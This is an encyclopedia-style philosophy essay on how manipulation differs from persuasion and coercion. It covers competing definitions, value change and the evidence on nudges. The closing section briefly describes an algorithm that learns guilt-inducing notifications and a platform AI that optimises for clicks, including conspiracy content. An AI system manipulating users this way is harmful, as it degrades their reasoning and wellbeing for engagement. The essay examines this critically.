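# Manipulation, legitimate influence and the range of a person's future values

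## Steering, values and the terms of the question

People shape one another's choices, beliefs and values all the time, as when parents raise children, doctors advise patients, advertisers sell things, and friends talk each other into and out of plans. People call some of this influence teaching or counsel and some of it manipulation, a word that usually carries moral disapproval. Philosophers tend to place manipulation between rational persuasion (offering a person reasons and evidence that they can examine and reject) and coercion (using force, or threats that leave no reasonable alternative), but they disagree about exactly what falls between the two.

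Everyday manipulation became a philosophical topic in its own right only recently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), one of the earliest sustained discussions came in a 1986 book on informed consent in medicine by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. The book discussed manipulation because many people think it makes consent invalid. A few philosophers had already written about manipulation in politics and advertising in the early 1980s. Worries about online manipulation have driven much of the recent interest. Another literature asks how a person's deepest values change, and whether anyone can rationally choose such a change. Both literatures bear on whether one person can steer another and still leave open the values the other may later hold.

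### Tonya and Irving

The encyclopedia's entry on manipulation begins with a case in which Tonya plans to do Y and her friend Irving wants her to do X. Suppose Y is taking a job abroad and X is staying in town. Irving steers Tonya if anything he does makes her more likely to stay. Steering in this broad sense can affect a choice, a belief or a value, and it can be unintentional. If Tonya stays partly because Irving looked miserable at dinner, he has steered her, even if he was only tired.

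He starts with rational persuasion. He tells Tonya that rents in the new city have doubled and shows her the listings. She can check them, weigh the rents against the salary and tell him that she is going anyway.

In the original case the arguments fail, and Irving, who is unwilling to use force, looks for other means. The entry lists ten. He might charm Tonya so that she wants to please him, or nag her for weeks. He might make her feel guilty about leaving, or feed a fear she already has about the move, such as falling ill alone in a foreign city. He might gaslight her, making her doubt her own judgement so that she leans on his. He might let her know that he will sulk, or end the friendship, if she goes. Each of these could reasonably be called manipulation in ordinary speech, depending on the details. If Tonya were planning something seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it might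 not be manipulative.

Now suppose Irving tells Tonya that her new employer is about to go bankrupt. He thinks the firm is sound, but he wants her to believe him. This is a lie on the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), which is telling another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. Irving has lied even if Tonya doesn't believe him, and even if the firm turns out to be insolvent. But on the traditional definition of deception, he deceives her only if he intentionally causes her to hold a false belief that he knows or believes to be false.

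A person can also deceive without lying. Irving could truthfully mention that his cousin joined the same firm and was home within a year, but leave out that the firm had promoted her to run the local office. Philosophers call this a palter, a true statement that the speaker uses to imply a falsehood. Silence can also deceive. If Tonya wrongly thinks that her visa forbids visits home, Irving can keep quiet so that she goes on thinking it.

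Finally, Irving might threaten Tonya. In *Coercion*, Kiener distinguishes physical coercion, where force determines what a person's body does, from volitional coercion, where the victim still acts, but to avoid a harm. Irving coerces Tonya physically if he locks her in on the morning of the flight, and volitionally if he threatens to break her arm and she cancels the ticket herself. An offer is usually different, because a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off for refusing. When Irving says he will pay half of Tonya's rent if she stays, he proposes to make her better off for complying.

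Whether someone is "worse off" depends on the point of comparison, and Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article still frames the debate, identified two candidates. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does A. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Irving's warning about the friendship is hard to classify by either measure. Losing him would leave Tonya worse off than she expected to be, yet he presumably has no duty to stay her friend, and she can reasonably accept the loss and go. People call this emotional blackmail and mostly treat it as manipulation. Theorists also disagree about what counts as coercion. Some hold that only illegitimate threats coerce, while others would include a police officer's legitimate order to drop a gun or be shot.

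### What changes in Tonya

The tactics also differ in which part of Tonya they reach. A standard model of decision helps to separate the parts. In expected utility theory, which Pettigrew (2017), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, takes as his starting point, a person rates an option by considering each way things might turn out, multiplying how much they value that outcome by how likely they think it is given the option, and adding up the results:

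V(a) = Σ P(s‖a) × U(a & s)

Here a is the option, s runs over the possible states of the world, P is the person's degree of belief in a state supposing they take the option, and U is the utility, or how much they value the outcome. Suppose Tonya thinks she has a 60% chance of settling happily abroad, which she values at 10, and a 40% chance of being lonely there, which she values at 0. Staying is worth 5 to her. Going scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so she goes.

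Irving can change Tonya's choice by altering different parts of this sum. A threat that takes 4 points off both outcomes of going lowers the score to 2, so she stays, but her beliefs about the city and what she cares about remain the same. A lie about how newcomers fare changes a belief. If it cuts her estimate of settling from 60% to 40%, the score falls to 4, and again she stays. Or he might leave her beliefs alone and get her to care more about being at home, so that staying is worth 7.

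That last change could be in a desire or in a value, because the utility figure covers every sort of wanting. Irving might make Tonya homesick by playing old songs the night before the deadline. Her homesickness is a desire, which she may think a poor guide and which may be gone by Friday. A value is a lasting concern by which a person judges what is worth wanting or doing. If, after a year of Irving's company, Tonya has come to believe that a good life is one spent near one's family, she will also judge the next job offer, and her own homesickness, by that standard.

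A changed value is harder for a person to check than the other changes. If Irving has given Tonya a false belief about newcomers, she can later check it against the facts, but if he has changed one of her values, he has changed part of what she would use to judge the change.

Pettigrew's examples show this without a manipulator. Cheragh is wondering whether to write a novel. Writing it will raise her literary standards, and the book will meet the standards she has now but not the higher ones, so she will regret whichever choice she makes. Aneri must choose between training as a police officer and a job in conservation. Police work leaves little room for self-direction, and she would find it frustrating given her present values. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. She expects that police training would make her care more about conformity, and that the work would then suit her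 slightly better than conservation suits her now. Pettigrew spends a book on whether someone in her position should judge by the values she has, the ones she will have, the ones she will hold longest, or some weighted mixture.

Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, had described the difficulty more generally, for big, irrevocable personal decisions that transform the core of what someone believes and wants. However carefully a person reasons about such a decision, they can reason only from their present beliefs and desires, and the person they become will judge what is rational on a different basis. Neither basis obviously takes precedence over the other.

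The same holds when someone else causes the change. Suppose Tonya stays, comes to put family first, and thanks Irving for it. Her thanks are sincere, but she is judging by a standard he helped give her. Her earlier self would have objected, but without having seen what she now sees in family life. For this reason, some philosophers call a change of values legitimate if the process that produced it was acceptable, whatever the merit of the new values.

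The difficulty is limited because most changes leave much of a person's outlook unchanged. Even if Tonya now puts family first, she may still care about honesty and be furious to learn about the paltering. Ullmann-Margalit herself granted that a person's general principles of rationality can survive the transformation intact.

A change of values also doesn't always come at a moment when anyone could stop and assess it. Ullmann-Margalit called it "drifting" when people make a series of small decisions and see only afterwards that together these determined the course of their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes love in a similar way. No single coffee or dinner transforms anyone, but after some decades a couple may find that their preferences and projects have changed almost entirely. Someone who wanted to alter Tonya's values could therefore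 try to do so gradually, without a dramatic occasion.

### Three questions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, a theory of manipulation has to answer two questions. The identification question is how to tell which influences are manipulative. The evaluation question is whether manipulation is always wrong, and what makes it wrong when it is. An answer to one constrains the answer to the other. For example, if manipulation includes all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and is always wrong, then it is always wrong to charm someone or dress up to make a good impression, which few people would accept.

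Many answers to the evaluation question appeal to autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) defines autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own, rather than ones produced by manipulation or another distorting outside force. Autonomy differs from freedom, the ability to act as one wants, because it concerns whether the wants are really one's own. Since this definition already mentions manipulation, anyone who wants to explain manipulation as a loss of autonomy must say what that loss is without referring to manipulation.

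A third question is whether an influence reduces what the person can later come to value. Tonya's range of future values is the set of values she could still come to hold, along with how likely she is to reach each one and how hard it would be. An influence may make some of these values less likely, or it may foreclose them, meaning that she can no longer reach them. It may also affect revisability, which is her ability to question a value she holds and give it up. Measuring such a range is a separate and hard problem.

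This question can have a different answer from the other two. Suppose Irving uses only honest argument to persuade Tonya to join a religious community that allows no outside books or visitors. Ten years later, there may be many ways of life that she can no longer seriously consider. Or suppose he wants her to take the job abroad and gets her onto the plane by nagging and guilt. Nagging and guilt are stock examples of manipulation, but she may end up among people whose concerns she had never imagined sharing.

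An influence can also narrow the range by keeping a person where they are. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract about AI systems, warns against both causing value change illegitimately and preventing value change that would have been legitimate. If Irving's sulking keeps Tonya at home, he prevents her from picking up the values she would have gained abroad, even though he may not change any she has now.

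The difficulty of going back matters, as well as whether it is possible. Ullmann-Margalit was interested in decisions that cannot be reversed, or not without unbearable hardship, and she thought it reasonable to break them into smaller steps where possible. Someone offered a professorship in an unfamiliar country might teach there for a term, and then perhaps spend a year there with the family, before deciding. Tonya could ask her new employer for a three-month trial, though if Irving suggested it, he would still be steering her.

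### Upbringing and everyday influence

In debates about free will, "manipulation" usually means reprogramming all or most of a person's mind, by brain surgery, supernatural intervention or extreme indoctrination. This is far more drastic than anything on Irving's list. Irving would manipulate Tonya in this sense if, for example, he hired a neurosurgeon to turn her overnight into a woman who had always wanted to stay. The entry on manipulation calls this global manipulation and contrasts it with the ordinary kind, and few philosophers have explored how the two are related. Many people think global manipulation takes away its victim's free will. It is much less clear whether a guilt trip does anything similar on a small scale.

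Other people had shaped Tonya's values before Irving spoke to her. Her parents decided her first language, her school and probably her religion, or lack of one, years before she could assess any of them. This continues in adulthood. The blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves I* cites research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift towards those of the society they join. Tonya's neighbours will steer her whether she emigrates or stays. There is no unsteered Tonya to compare with either outcome, so a complaint against Irving has to be about the kind of steering he did.

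Even careful advisers cannot avoid influence. A surgeon has to give an operation's 90% survival rate, its 10% death rate, or both, with one first. Some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear about survival. A surgeon who picks the wording to shift the decision is using a nudge, a deliberate change in how a choice is presented that removes no options and makes no threats. Some defenders of nudges argue that choosing the framing on purpose cannot be manipulative, because some framing is inevitable.

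The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers them with the example of a crowded subway car. Jones is on his way to a job interview and is bound to bump into other passengers. One is a rival for the same job, and Jones deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. The inevitability of some bumping does not excuse this. Similarly, somebody was always going to influence Tonya, but that does not settle whether Irving may use her guilt to keep her in town.

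## What makes an influence manipulative

Philosophers mostly test definitions of manipulation against cases. A definition is too broad if it covers influence that hardly anyone would call manipulative, and too narrow if it misses influence that nearly everyone would. Five cases help to tell the main definitions apart:

- **Subliminal advert.** A cinema flashes "Drink Coke" on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience goes out and buys it. Real subliminal adverts almost certainly don't work this well.
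- **Smoking warning.** A cigarette packet shows a diseased lung to a smoker who already knows the risks.
- **Guilt trip.** Mike thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter Janice to visit. He spends a weekend telling her how ill with worry her parents will be, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. The case comes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill.
- **Surgeon.** The surgeon from the earlier example gives only the 90% survival rate, because more patients then agree to the operation.
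- **Interview suit.** An applicant wears a suit to a job interview and will never wear it again.

Most people would presumably call the advert and the guilt trip manipulative and the suit harmless. Philosophers disagree about the surgeon.

### Bypassing reason

According to Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the most popular account of manipulation goes back to Lawrence Stern, who described it as "subverting or by-passing another person's rational or moral capacities" to get some result. An influence bypasses reason if it works without engaging the person's reasoning, and subverts reason if it engages their reasoning but makes them reason badly.

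The subliminal advert fits this account best. The cinema-goers never consider whether to buy a Coke, because they don't notice the advert. But if bypassing has to be this complete, the account is far too narrow. None of Irving's ten tactics would count as manipulation, since Tonya keeps deliberating through all of them.

If instead any influence that works by something other than reasons bypasses reason, then the picture of the lung is manipulative, because it tells the smoker nothing new. So is the suit, which is poor evidence of how the applicant will usually look or behave, and so is a friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder. *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (Cohen, 2025) points out that speech would fail this test too. A listener works out from the tone whether "Go on, do as you said!" is an order, a plea or a sneer, and the tone isn't a reason for anything. The paper adds that the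 same act often both makes an argument and influences people in other ways, so manipulation can't be defined by contrast with rational persuasion.

One could reply that feelings are part of reason. Fear of lung cancer is a sensible response to smoking, so a picture that produces this fear appeals to reason. On this view the warning is not manipulative, but defenders of the account must still explain which appeals to feeling are, and that is close to the original question.

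Later versions keep the idea that manipulation works against reason but give different accounts of how. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals." This description covers values as well as single choices, though it leaves open which ways of adopting a goal count as perverted. Jason Hanna suggests that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of nonrational means that make the target's deliberation worse. The smoking warning isn't manipulative in this sense if the picture helps smokers think better about smoking.

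Moti Gorin showed that a person can deliberate perfectly well and still be a victim. In his example, Jacques believes in God, and also believes that without God he would have no reason to live. His cousin James stands to inherit his money. James finds the best arguments for atheism and presents them, and Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. Nothing went wrong with Jacques's reasoning. Gorin concludes that a manipulator deliberately fails to track reasons, and that this can happen in several ways. On his definition, A manipulates B if A deliberately and without coercion influences B to do something, and one of these conditions holds:

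1. A believes that B lacks sufficient reason to do it.
2. A believes that B has sufficient reason, but that reason is not what motivates A.
3. B's reason does motivate A, but A deliberately leads B to act for some other reason.
4. A uses means of influence that do not reliably track reasons.

The second condition explains what is wrong with James, who wants the money. It also applies to a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it herself.

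The fourth condition raises the pat on the shoulder again. Cohen's more interesting objection concerns motives. David hopes to meet a friend of Dina's who will go to a party only if Dina goes. In one version, Dina asks him whether she should go, and he truthfully says that she would meet useful people there. In another, David approaches her with the same advice, knowing that she is attracted to him and may take it as a sign of interest. His motive is the same in both versions, but Cohen thinks he manipulates Dina only in the second. If Cohen is right, Gorin's conditions don't settle whether an influence is manipulative, because someone applying them must already sense which hidden motives matter. A defender of Gorin could answer that David manipulates Dina a little in both versions.

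In an account published in 2025, Massimo Renzo drops the idea of bypassing and holds that manipulators need their targets to reason, and exploit the fact that they do. On his account, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. Irving could therefore manipulate Tonya into taking a job that is best for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation raises a difficulty for all accounts of this kind: "reasons" can mean several things. Tonya may have a prudential reason to go and a moral reason to stay, or a reason that exists whether or not she knows about it. The account is hard to test until it specifies which of these the manipulator interferes with.

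### Hidden influence

Another definition is that manipulators hide what they are doing. The political theorist Alan Ware proposed a version in 1981. As Noggle (2021) describes it in *Manipulation in Politics*, A manipulates B if four things are true: (1) A changes B's tastes, lifestyle or values, or what B chooses, or B's reasons for choosing it; (2) A limits B's alternatives or "structures" them, for example by withholding information, to make the choice A wants more likely; (3) B doesn't know about A's effect on the choice, or doesn't understand it; and (4) people would normally hold someone in A's position morally responsible for the results.

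Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a simpler version in 2019, which has been influential in work on technology. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person isn't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of by trying to understand what was affecting their decision. Under this definition, influence that the target notices is only attempted manipulation.

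The view that manipulation is hidden influence fits the subliminal advert and the surgeon, since few patients notice that the choice of percentage is affecting them. It also clearly separates manipulation from coercion, which Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, thinks is its main attraction. If Tonya sees exactly what Irving is doing and willingly goes along, it is hard to say what he has done wrong. If she sees it and cannot help going along, he seems to have coerced her. Manipulation can fall between these two cases because she does not see what he is doing.

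But plenty of manipulation is obvious. Janice can see that her father is trying to make her feel guilty, and it works anyway. A teenager who nags for a new phone isn't hiding anything. Gorin describes a man competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, and he doesn't hide that he wants her to relapse.

Klenk adds a case in which the influence affects one of a person's values. Zaire is an expert in targeted advertising and does not plan to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision.

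Defenders of the hidden-influence view have responded to such cases by changing what must be hidden. Some say that manipulators must hide their intentions, even if the influence is open. This fits a false friend like Iago in *Othello*, but not the teenager, who is open about wanting a phone. Gregory Whitfield requires only that the manipulator can plausibly deny the intention, though it is unclear why nagging should stop being manipulative when the nagger can't deny it. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, suggest a better reply, that a person can know in the abstract that someone is manipulating them but lose sight of it in the moment. Zaire might understand the advertising industry and still not notice how the fortieth picture of a pram is affecting her. This reply is less convincing for Janice, who can notice her guilt growing.

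Klenk has a further objection that doesn't rely on intuitions about these cases. Suppose a car dealer plays on a buyer's pride by asking him to imagine his colleagues' faces when they see him in the car. If the buyer sees through this, then on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's view the dealer has not manipulated him, even though the dealer did just what he would have done to a less alert customer. The view also suggests that people could abolish manipulation by learning to spot it, and Klenk worries that governments would then educate the public and leave the manipulators alone. Defenders could avoid the objection by defining manipulation as attempted hidden influence, but some have rejected this weaker version, and it doesn't help with the case of the teenager.

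### Trickery

Other philosophers compare manipulation with deception. Robert Goodin's 1980 book on political manipulation defined it as power exercised deceptively and against the target's "putative will", meaning what the target would otherwise have done. Noggle replies with a television advert from the 1964 American presidential election, which shows a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion and implies that Barry Goldwater is likely to start a war. Many people treat the advert as a textbook case of political manipulation, but Noggle finds it hard to say what is deceptive about an appeal to fear.

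Noggle's broader account from 1996 can handle this. He proposed that certain norms or ideals govern beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make the target's fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it settles on something that matters less for the decision, and an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation, as when someone is terrified of a small risk. Claudia Mills described much the same thing in terms of reasons, with the manipulator knowingly offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. Barnhill's version adds that falling short is typically, or likely, not in the target's interest.

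Iago is the model for these accounts. He gives Othello false beliefs, suspicions that the evidence doesn't support and a jealousy that nothing justifies. The accounts also explain why the smoking warning isn't manipulative. On Noggle's test, an influence is manipulative if the influencer is trying to degrade the other person's position as a decision-maker rather than improve it. A picture that makes a smoker feel the seriousness of a risk she has dismissed improves her position.

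These philosophers disagree about whose standards count. On some accounts, including Mills's and Noggle's, manipulators try to produce a state that they themselves regard as faulty. On others, the state has to be faulty in fact. These accounts differ on Barnhill's case, in which Mike believes that Janice ought to feel extremely guilty for worrying her parents. If his standards count, he is correcting her feelings rather than manipulating her.

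The same problem is worse when an influence changes a value. A false belief is faulty because it doesn't match the facts, but it is much harder to say what makes a value faulty. In Noggle's account, a desire is faulty if the person's own beliefs about what there is reason to do don't support it. A psychologist who conditions a patient to want what the patient already thinks worth wanting is therefore doing therapy. Suppose that over a year Irving gradually changes both what Tonya wants and what she thinks worth wanting. At the end her desires and her beliefs about reasons agree, so the account gives no obvious grounds for objecting to the result, and any fault must be in the process that led to it.

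Cohen thinks it may be possible to manipulate someone without leading them astray. He imagines that Daphne wants Gabby to choose D, while Gabby doesn't mind whether she ends up with A or D. Daphne gives her decent arguments for B. Once Gabby is used to B, C seems sensible, and after C it seems natural to move on to D. Each step is reasonable and Gabby is content with where she ends up, but she never notices that Daphne planned all the steps. Cohen says that Daphne has manipulated her. Someone who thinks rational persuasion is never manipulative might say that Daphne only persuaded Gabby patiently.

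Peer pressure is a clearer counterexample. When teenagers tell a friend that they will think less of him if he doesn't smoke, he may be right to believe them, and his wish to keep his friends is not faulty either. Nagging and emotional blackmail also need no trickery.

The trickery account also seems too broad in places. Wearing a suit to an interview creates an impression that one day's clothes cannot justify, but Noggle himself doubts that this is manipulation. In Cohen's example, a grumpy man who doesn't want to talk falsely tells a stranger that he has no idea whether the road leads to the market. He has deceived the stranger, but he has no plan for him and has given no thought to how the stranger's mind works.

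### Pressure and mistakes

Nagging and peer pressure are easier to explain if manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King, in their 1986 book on informed consent, imagine a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Faden, Beauchamp and King count such cases as manipulation because refusing would be awkward and difficult, but not overwhelmingly so. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver put the upper limit of manipulation at the point where the incentive is so strong that one couldn't reasonably expect any rational person to resist it.

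The amount of pressure is a poor guide to whether an influence is manipulative. Cohen compares a gang member who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes with a bored rich man who offers you a million dollars for them. You may find the million much harder to refuse, yet the threat is coercive and the offer is at most manipulative. The pressure account also doesn't cover the subliminal advert or the surgeon, since neither puts pressure on anyone. Most of the philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that some manipulation works through pressure.

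Joel Rudinow's 1978 paper combined the two ideas, defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The second part was meant to cover pressure. The definition covers more cases than either part does alone, but it doesn't explain why one word applies to both deceiving people and pressuring them, which seem to be quite different activities.

In his 2025 book, Noggle explains manipulation as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake, a view he calls the Mistake Account. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty belief, emotion or other state of mind. In pressure, it is an akratic choice, in which the person acts against their own better judgement through weakness of will.

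In the earlier example, going abroad scored 6 for Tonya and staying scored 5. Suppose Irving's nagging lowers the score for going to 5.5, because she will have to put up with him until she leaves. She still thinks going is the better choice, but one evening she gives in just to make him stop. On Noggle's account, Irving has manipulated her, because he has got her to overreact to a small annoyance. If he could make her life so unpleasant that going dropped to 4, staying would be the sensible choice. He would then have changed her incentives, perhaps coercively, without causing her to make a mistake.

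Manipulative pressure probably doesn't always work like this. In Cohen's example, one parent wants to go camping and the other doesn't. In the middle of the discussion, the first parent asks the children who wants to go camping, and they cheer. The second parent now judges, correctly, that going is better than disappointing them. This looks like manipulation, even though nobody has made a mistake or shown weakness of will.

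Noggle could reply that the parent manipulated the situation and not the person. Rudinow's paper contains a well-known example of the difference. A man wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic, but the admitting officer refuses him. He climbs a water tower and pretends to be suicidal, and the police bring him back and recommend that the clinic keep him overnight. He has tricked the police, while the officer isn't fooled but has to admit him anyway. Noggle first designed his theory for what the man does to the police, and the camping trip may be more like what the man does to the officer. But the line between the two is hard to draw. When Irving says that he will end the friendship if Tonya leaves, he too changes her situation, since she can no longer have both the job and the friend, yet he also seems to be acting directly on her.

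Cohen gives another case that this reply doesn't cover. A friend is dithering between two options, and everyone can see that he will end up choosing the one that is best by his own standards. You hurry and prod him until he shouts that he'll take it. You have pressured him into the right choice. Noggle might answer that choosing in order to escape the prodding is a mistake even when the choice is correct, much as Renzo allows that someone can do the right thing for the wrong reason. Cohen also doubts that giving in to pressure is always a lapse. People who live among others need to be somewhat willing to give way, partly because the others may see something that they don't.

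### Careless influence

On Klenk's definition, M aims to manipulate S if M wants S to do, think or feel something, uses some method to bring it about, and disregards whether that method reveals to S whatever reasons S has for doing, thinking or feeling it. M would have used the method even if it had revealed no reasons at all.

Manipulation in this sense doesn't require secrecy, a bad outcome or a failure of reasoning. The companies that show Zaire baby products want her to buy them, and would use the same adverts whether or not these helped her to see any reason for having a child. James is presumably manipulative too, because he chose good arguments for atheism only because they were the most effective. A mugger, by contrast, has to care about showing his victim a reason to hand over the wallet, because his threat works only if the victim sees one. Klenk can therefore separate manipulation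 from coercion without appealing to secrecy.

It also makes emotional blackmail hard for him to classify as manipulation. Irving's threat to end the friendship gives Tonya a reason to stay, and he wants her to see that reason clearly. He seems no more careless than the mugger, though most people would say that he is manipulating her. Cohen describes a case that raises a similar problem, although he meant it as an objection to Gorin. Michael gives Rachel excellent advice for excellent reasons, and plans to follow it himself. He knows that she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he hides his enthusiasm to keep her from rejecting the advice. He takes great care to ensure that she sees her reasons, but Cohen still considers him manipulative.

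Klenk's definition covers a lot of everyday behaviour. For example, parents who get a small child into her coat by making a game of it don't much care whether the game shows her why coats are useful. Klenk accepts this. He treats "manipulation" as a neutral description and thinks careless influence is often permissible, especially with young children. Anyone who uses the word as a criticism will find the definition too broad.

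### Doing without a definition

After so many counterexamples, some philosophers have concluded that manipulation can't be defined. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that it has many typical features, such as deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and playing on nonrational impulses, but that none of them is necessary or sufficient. She called this "combinatorial vagueness."

In his 2025 book, Cohen argues that to see something as manipulation is to see it through a metaphor, in which one person operates another like a machine. How well the metaphor fits depends on features such as whether the influencer means to treat the target that way, gets into the target's head, exploits a psychological vulnerability or hides what is going on. It also depends on whether the effects are unwelcome to the target and how far the influence departs from what people expect in the situation. None of these features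 is essential, and most come in degrees, so cases range from obvious manipulation to obvious non-manipulation with no boundary in between.

This explains the interview suit better than the other accounts do, because everyone expects applicants to dress up. It also explains why philosophers who try to apply a strict definition keep having to rely on their intuitions about what manipulation is.

A drawback of Cohen's view is that it is hard to refute. Critics can test a definition by applying it to a new case and arguing that the result is wrong. A defender of Cohen's list can accommodate almost any result by giving more weight to one feature or another. Jongepier and Klenk also point out that if manipulative acts have no element in common, no single moral objection applies to all of them.

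This may not matter in practice. Barnhill has suggested asking which feature of an influence prompted the complaint, and whether that sort of influence is a problem. Cass Sunstein, who has proposed a legal right against manipulation, uses an approximate definition. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), he describes manipulation as influence that does not respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice, and says only that this captures many cases.

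The argument continues. In *Manipulation*, De Marco and Davies announced a debate between Noggle and Cohen in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, scheduled for September 2026, with comments by four other authors in March 2027.

### The five cases compared

The table applies each account to the five cases. Some verdicts depend on details that the cases leave open.

| Account | Subliminal advert | Smoking warning | Guilt trip | Surgeon's "90% survival" | Interview suit |
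|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, strictly | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Bypassing reason, loosely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden influence | Yes | No | No | Yes, if the patient doesn't notice | Probably not |
| Trickery | Yes | No, if the fear fits the risk | Yes, if the guilt is excessive | Disputed | Apparently yes |
| Pressure | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Induced mistake | Yes | No, if the fear fits the risk | Yes, if the guilt is excessive or Janice gives in against her judgement | Disputed | Apparently yes |
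| Careless influence | Yes | No, if its designers want smokers to grasp the danger | Yes | Yes, unless the wording is meant to make the odds clearer | Probably |
| No definition (cluster of features) | Clear case | Weak case | Fairly clear case | Borderline | Weak case |

No account with a strict definition matches the ordinary answer in every column. Defining manipulation as hidden influence leaves out the guilt trip, and defining it as pressure leaves out the advert. Definitions based on trickery or induced mistakes do well on the other cases, but they count the suit as manipulation, contrary to the ordinary answer. It would be reasonable to accept that result and call the suit very mild manipulation, but then manipulation is not always something to complain about.

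### Nudges

The surgeon's choice of words is a nudge, and philosophers have argued about nudges more than about any other borderline case. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term, used it for changes that help people make better choices. Some nudges only give information or make it easier to understand. These seem the least suspect, though someone still has to select the information. A calorie label, for example, encourages people to choose food for its effect on their health rather than its taste. The harder cases rely on habits of mind that people don't notice. In Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example, a cafeteria puts the healthy food first and at eye level, and more customers take it.

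Noggle has argued that nudging customers toward a salad by placing it at eye level can be trickery, because they respond to its position, which is no reason to eat it. Cohen answers that there is nothing substandard about taking the food in front of you, because nobody can examine everything and a worker with a short lunch break may sensibly settle for something good enough. He adds that the cafeteria customer falls no further short of an ideal than the interviewer who likes a smart suit, so Noggle should treat the two alike.

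Some framing is unavoidable, but the example of Jones on the crowded train shows that this alone doesn't excuse a nudge. The example doesn't show that choosing a frame on purpose is always manipulative, because bumping a rival out of the door would have been wrong in an empty carriage too. A surgeon who thinks patients exaggerate small risks, and picks wording that corrects for this, may leave them with a more accurate view of the operation. On Noggle's or Klenk's account, the surgeon's purpose matters a great deal. On the hidden-influence view it matters much less, because patients don't notice the effect of the wording, whatever the surgeon's purpose.

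Researchers also disagree about how well nudges work. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of about 0.43 standard deviations, which is usually considered small to medium. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published results tends to be too high. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier et al., 2022) reanalysed the same data with a correction for this and found an average of 0.04, close to nothing. In that reanalysis, results still varied a good deal, so some nudges may work well even if the average one doesn't.

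Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided part of the problem by obtaining every trial run by two American "nudge units," teams that test nudges for government agencies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. The nudges raised uptake of the encouraged behavior by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. They attributed most of the gap to publication bias. The 1.4-point figure is probably the best guide to what ordinary government nudges achieve, since it includes the nudges that failed.

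An effect of this size means that most people would have done the same thing without the nudge. If a letter to a million people changes what 14,000 of them do, it may still have manipulated those 14,000, depending on how it changed their minds. We also can't learn much about people's values from these averages, because the trials mostly measured single actions.

### Manipulation without an intention

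Most accounts assume that the manipulator is trying to do something. Marcia Baron illustrates why with the example of someone who apologises for manipulating you but says they didn't mean to and had no idea they were doing it. Such an apology would be normal for stepping on your foot, but it sounds wrong for manipulation, which seems to require at least a being that can form intentions.

Accounts differ on what a manipulator must intend. On Noggle's 1996 account, the manipulator must try to make the target fall short of some ideal. Baron thinks it is enough to aim to get someone to do what you want while being reckless about how you do it, even if you aren't aware that you have this aim. Mike fits her description well, because he wants Janice to stay at home and doesn't consider whether a weekend of guilt is a decent way to keep her there.

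Kate Manne argues that people can behave manipulatively without consciously intending to, and even while consciously intending not to. She describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. The presents make them feel guilty and seem designed to, but Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Someone who thinks manipulation requires intention could deny that Joan manipulates anybody. But a strict intention requirement would also rule out manipulation by small children, who can be skilled at getting their way long before they could form a plan to corrupt a parent's deliberation.

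Software has made this issue pressing. An algorithm might test different notifications on an app's users and keep whichever ones bring back the most people. It may settle on messages that make users feel guilty for staying away. Many would call these messages manipulative if a person had written them for that purpose, but here nobody chose guilt as the method, and the designers may not know that the algorithm found it. *Defining Manipulation* describes a similar case, in which a social media platform's AI learns which videos each user is most likely to click on, whether they are about tennis, immigration or the latest conspiracy theory.

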